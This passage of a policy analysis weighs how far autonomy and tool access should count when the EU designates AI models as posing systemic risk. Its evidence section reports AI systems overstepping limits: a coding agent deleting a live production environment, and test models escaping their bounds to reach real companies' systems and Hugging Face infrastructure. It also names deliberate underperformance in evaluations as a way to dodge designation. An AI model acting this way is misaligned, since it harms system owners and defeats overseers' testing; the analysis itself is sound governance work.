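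The European Commission similarly explained in an earlier Q&A that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The mention of scaffolding is striking because a scaffold is not part of the model, and another company often builds it.

### What The Future Society has asked for

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has studied how the Act applies to agents, but its public recommendations do not go as far as supporting heavy weight for autonomy and tool access. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the organisation's research, Staes-Polet (2025) assigned particular responsibility for agents to model providers because they have the most resources and expertise. That view concerns who should do the work once the rules apply, and it leaves open which models the Commission should designate.

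*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which has two co-authors from The Future Society, mostly analyses agents that already run on a systemic-risk model, so designation is not its main subject. In May, in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) asked for technical standards that deal with agents explicitly and for more guidance to providers of systemic-risk models. For example, they want the AI Office to explain how far a provider must foresee other companies building its model into agents. They did not ask for new weights in Annex XIII.

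According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter that The Future Society and other groups sent to EU leaders in the autumn calls for full enforcement and for the means to verify what providers report, including their compute use.

### The case for heavy weight

The argument for giving autonomy and tool access heavy weight has three premises: a model that acts can cause harm that a model that only answers cannot, some models that act well fall below the compute threshold, and designation is how the Act can reach them.

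Good evidence supports the first premise. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, which led to a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. A chatbot could have recommended the deletion, but a person would have had to carry it out and might have noticed the mistake. Faroldi (2026) adds in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent, so a filter that checks single outputs may miss the harm.

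However, the premise concerns the kind of harm, not its size. In an experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked, but the losses were trivial. A weak agent with broad permissions mostly endangers the people who granted them. Harm on the scale of the EU market usually also requires substantial capability, and a very capable model can contribute to some of the worst harms just by answering questions, for instance about weapons. Autonomy therefore adds more danger to a capable model than to a weak one.

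Kimi K2, at roughly 30% of the compute threshold, supports the second premise, though one model from July 2025 is limited evidence. Some may also cite the incidents of 2026. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed cases in which a model left the bounds of a test and got into real systems. Google's model reached the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

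These incidents are strong evidence that autonomy matters to risk, but they don't show that the compute threshold missed any of the models involved, which were almost certainly above it. The companies do not appear to have published the training compute, but Llama 3.1 405B had already used four times the threshold in 2024, and leading developers have trained much larger models since. Also, only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that OpenAI had to report an incident in July, when its models compromised part of the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May. Since the Commission has announced no designations, OpenAI's models most likely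 had systemic-risk status because of their compute.

The incidents exposed legal doubt about how the Act applies to models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is built around placing products on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. Giving autonomy more weight would not settle this question.

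The incidents support reading point (e) as a question of ability. The models reached systems that nobody had meant them to access, so a list of the tools their developers supplied would have understated what they could reach.

The third premise is legally correct, within the limits of the equivalence requirement, but designation is useful only if the resulting duties suit agents. Faroldi doubts that they do. Under the systemic-risk rules, providers are expected to foresee harms before deployment, and many of the Code of Practice's mitigations, such as filtering inputs and outputs, were designed for models that produce an answer and stop. But Faroldi also recommends writing separate mitigations for agents into the Code. Those mitigations would apply only to providers whose models already have systemic-risk status, so the criticism is a better argument for improving the duties than for designating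 fewer models.

### The case against, and the replies

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". Relying heavily on autonomy would make designation even less predictable, because developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but not its autonomy. An agent's results also vary with the setting. Anthropic's vending agent did much better in a second trial at the company's offices, yet the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

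The legal part of this worry has a fair answer, since a provider below the threshold takes on the extra duties only after an individual decision and so cannot break them unknowingly. The Commission could also publish its tests and pass marks in advance. The measurement problem is harder to answer, because evaluators would have to test a model on several kinds of work and treat a high score on only one as weak evidence.

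Another objection is that nearly every new model can use tools, so tool access no longer distinguishes one model from another. This objection defeats any rule based only on whether a model can use tools, but it is much weaker against a test of how much the model accomplishes with them, such as METR's time horizon.

Providers might also withhold tools to avoid designation and then supply them later. If the Commission tests every candidate in a standard scaffold, withholding them gains the provider nothing. Withholding tools is also difficult because customers can attach their own. To prevent that, the provider would have to train the ability to use tools out of the model, which would make it less useful but also less risky. Deliberate underperformance in tests is a more serious form of gaming.

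#### Would rules on systems do the job better?

Some of an agent's risks arise only once somebody deploys it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that the provider's basic task is to inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, none of which a model has on its own. Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that model providers cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of tools and surroundings. The rules on systems may reach further than they first appear to, since draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service.

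That is a good argument for controlling permissions and human approval at the level of the system, but it is weaker on misuse. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only model providers must address the risk that criminals will use an agent for sophisticated cyberattacks, while the companies that provide agents have only general cybersecurity duties. The detailed misuse duties are part of the systemic-risk regime, so if a capable agent runs on a model that the Commission has not designated, there may be no company in the chain with a duty to assess that risk. Some safeguards also work better in the model itself. For example, training a model not to generate prohibited content is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add its own filter.

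A related objection is that autonomy can be assessed after classification. The Code already requires providers to test their models with tools, and loss of control is one of four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess. This objection is right about models above the threshold, where autonomy need not be considered in classification. But a provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to assess these risks unless the Commission designates the model, and the Commission needs evidence to do so.

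### Rival grounds for designation

Autonomy is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, and the Commission could use some of the others to argue for designating a model that has no autonomy.

The best developed alternative is reach. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side of a political question has little effect on any one user, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not advanced. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly occurring already. They do not make that second claim about the dangers of frontier capabilities.

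Under their proposal, companies that offer models to at least a few thousand users would report monthly user numbers, and the authority would add up the figures for each model. The total number of users would count toward systemic risk only if it were much higher, perhaps in the millions. They present the number of users as one criterion among others and leave open whether the Act allows the authority to require such reports.

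User numbers are easier to check than autonomy, but they are a poor measure of what agents do. Röttger and colleagues exclude from their user counts people who encounter a model's output indirectly, for example through an automated decision, because otherwise almost everyone online would count. Someone running a hundred agents that write to thousands of strangers could therefore count as one user. Autonomy is the criterion that would identify a model that has few users but could have a large effect.

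Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre proposes adding safety benchmarks to capability tests as a second trigger for designation. The two could give different results, since a very autonomous model may behave well and a mediocre one may be easy to misuse.

#### A protein model without autonomy

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that the Commission should designate ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this subjective judgement on the model's documentation and did not test it. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much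 to the danger.

Qureshi and colleagues base their legal argument on point (d) of Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. The first obstacle is that ESM3 may not be a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's rule of thumb requires a model to generate human language, which ESM3 does not do, and the guidelines give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They suggest that the easiest remedy is for the Commission to interpret generality more broadly and then designate the model, preferably while revising its guidelines.

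They give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, and attribute this to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That is probably a mistake. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. This matters because the smallest version, the one anyone can download, may fall below even the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose AI models.

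Equivalence is a second obstacle, since ESM3 cannot do most of what the leading models do. But point (d) refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, so the Commission could argue for comparing ESM3 with the best models for biological sequences. Either way, any danger from ESM3 would not come from autonomy, so a rule that required high autonomy would exclude it from the start.

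### Three rules applied to four models

"Heavy weight" could mean several things in practice, and three possible rules show how much depends on the choice.

A compute-first rule would limit the Commission to models close to the threshold, say those trained with at least half of 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would use autonomy to decide which of them to designate. An overall assessment would weigh all the criteria, and no single one would be enough for designation. A sufficiency rule would make high autonomy combined with tool use enough for designation, regardless of the other criteria.

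The results below are the author's own analysis. The Commission has not adopted any of these rules in this form.

| | Compute first, autonomy as tie-breaker | Overall assessment | High autonomy with tool use sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | No, at about 30% of the threshold | Possible in July 2025, unlikely now | Now only if "high" means a fixed level |
| ESM3 | No, at about a tenth of the threshold or less | Only if it counts as a general-purpose AI model, and then on biological grounds | No |
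| Small model in a third party's scaffold | No | No, unless the ability proves to be in the weights | Yes, if the model gets credit for the scaffold's work |
| Model above the threshold, offered without tools | Already presumed to qualify | Already presumed to qualify | Already presumed to qualify |

Under the compute-first rule, Kimi K2's designation depends on what counts as "close" to the compute threshold. If the Commission considered models with at least a quarter of the threshold compute, Kimi K2 would be eligible and its autonomy would decide whether it was designated. The rule therefore needs a second threshold, which would be as arbitrary as the first and would also go out of date.

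The date matters more under the other two rules. If the time horizon of the leading models kept doubling every seven months, it grew about fivefold in the 17 months after Kimi K2's release. A model that was level with the leaders in July 2025 would now be far behind them. The sufficiency rule could still apply to it if the threshold were a fixed level of autonomy, but that would conflict with the equivalence requirement.

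The sufficiency rule could go wrong in the case of the small model. If the ability comes mostly from the scaffold, the company that trained the model could face duties for an ability it did not create. The rule is therefore defensible only if the Commission also tests an older model in the same scaffold. If the ability is in the weights, the case resembles Kimi K2's at its release.

All three rules are irrelevant for the model above the threshold, because the presumption already applies and a lack of tools would probably not be enough to rebut it.

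The rules differ most on a kind of model missing from the table. Such a model is new, was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the leading models on long tasks with tools, has average exam results and has few users in the Union. Under the compute-first rule, the Commission would not designate it, although Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider more than compute. It would designate the model under the sufficiency rule, even though recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. An overall assessment could lead to either result, and the Commission has published nothing that would let the provider predict the outcome.
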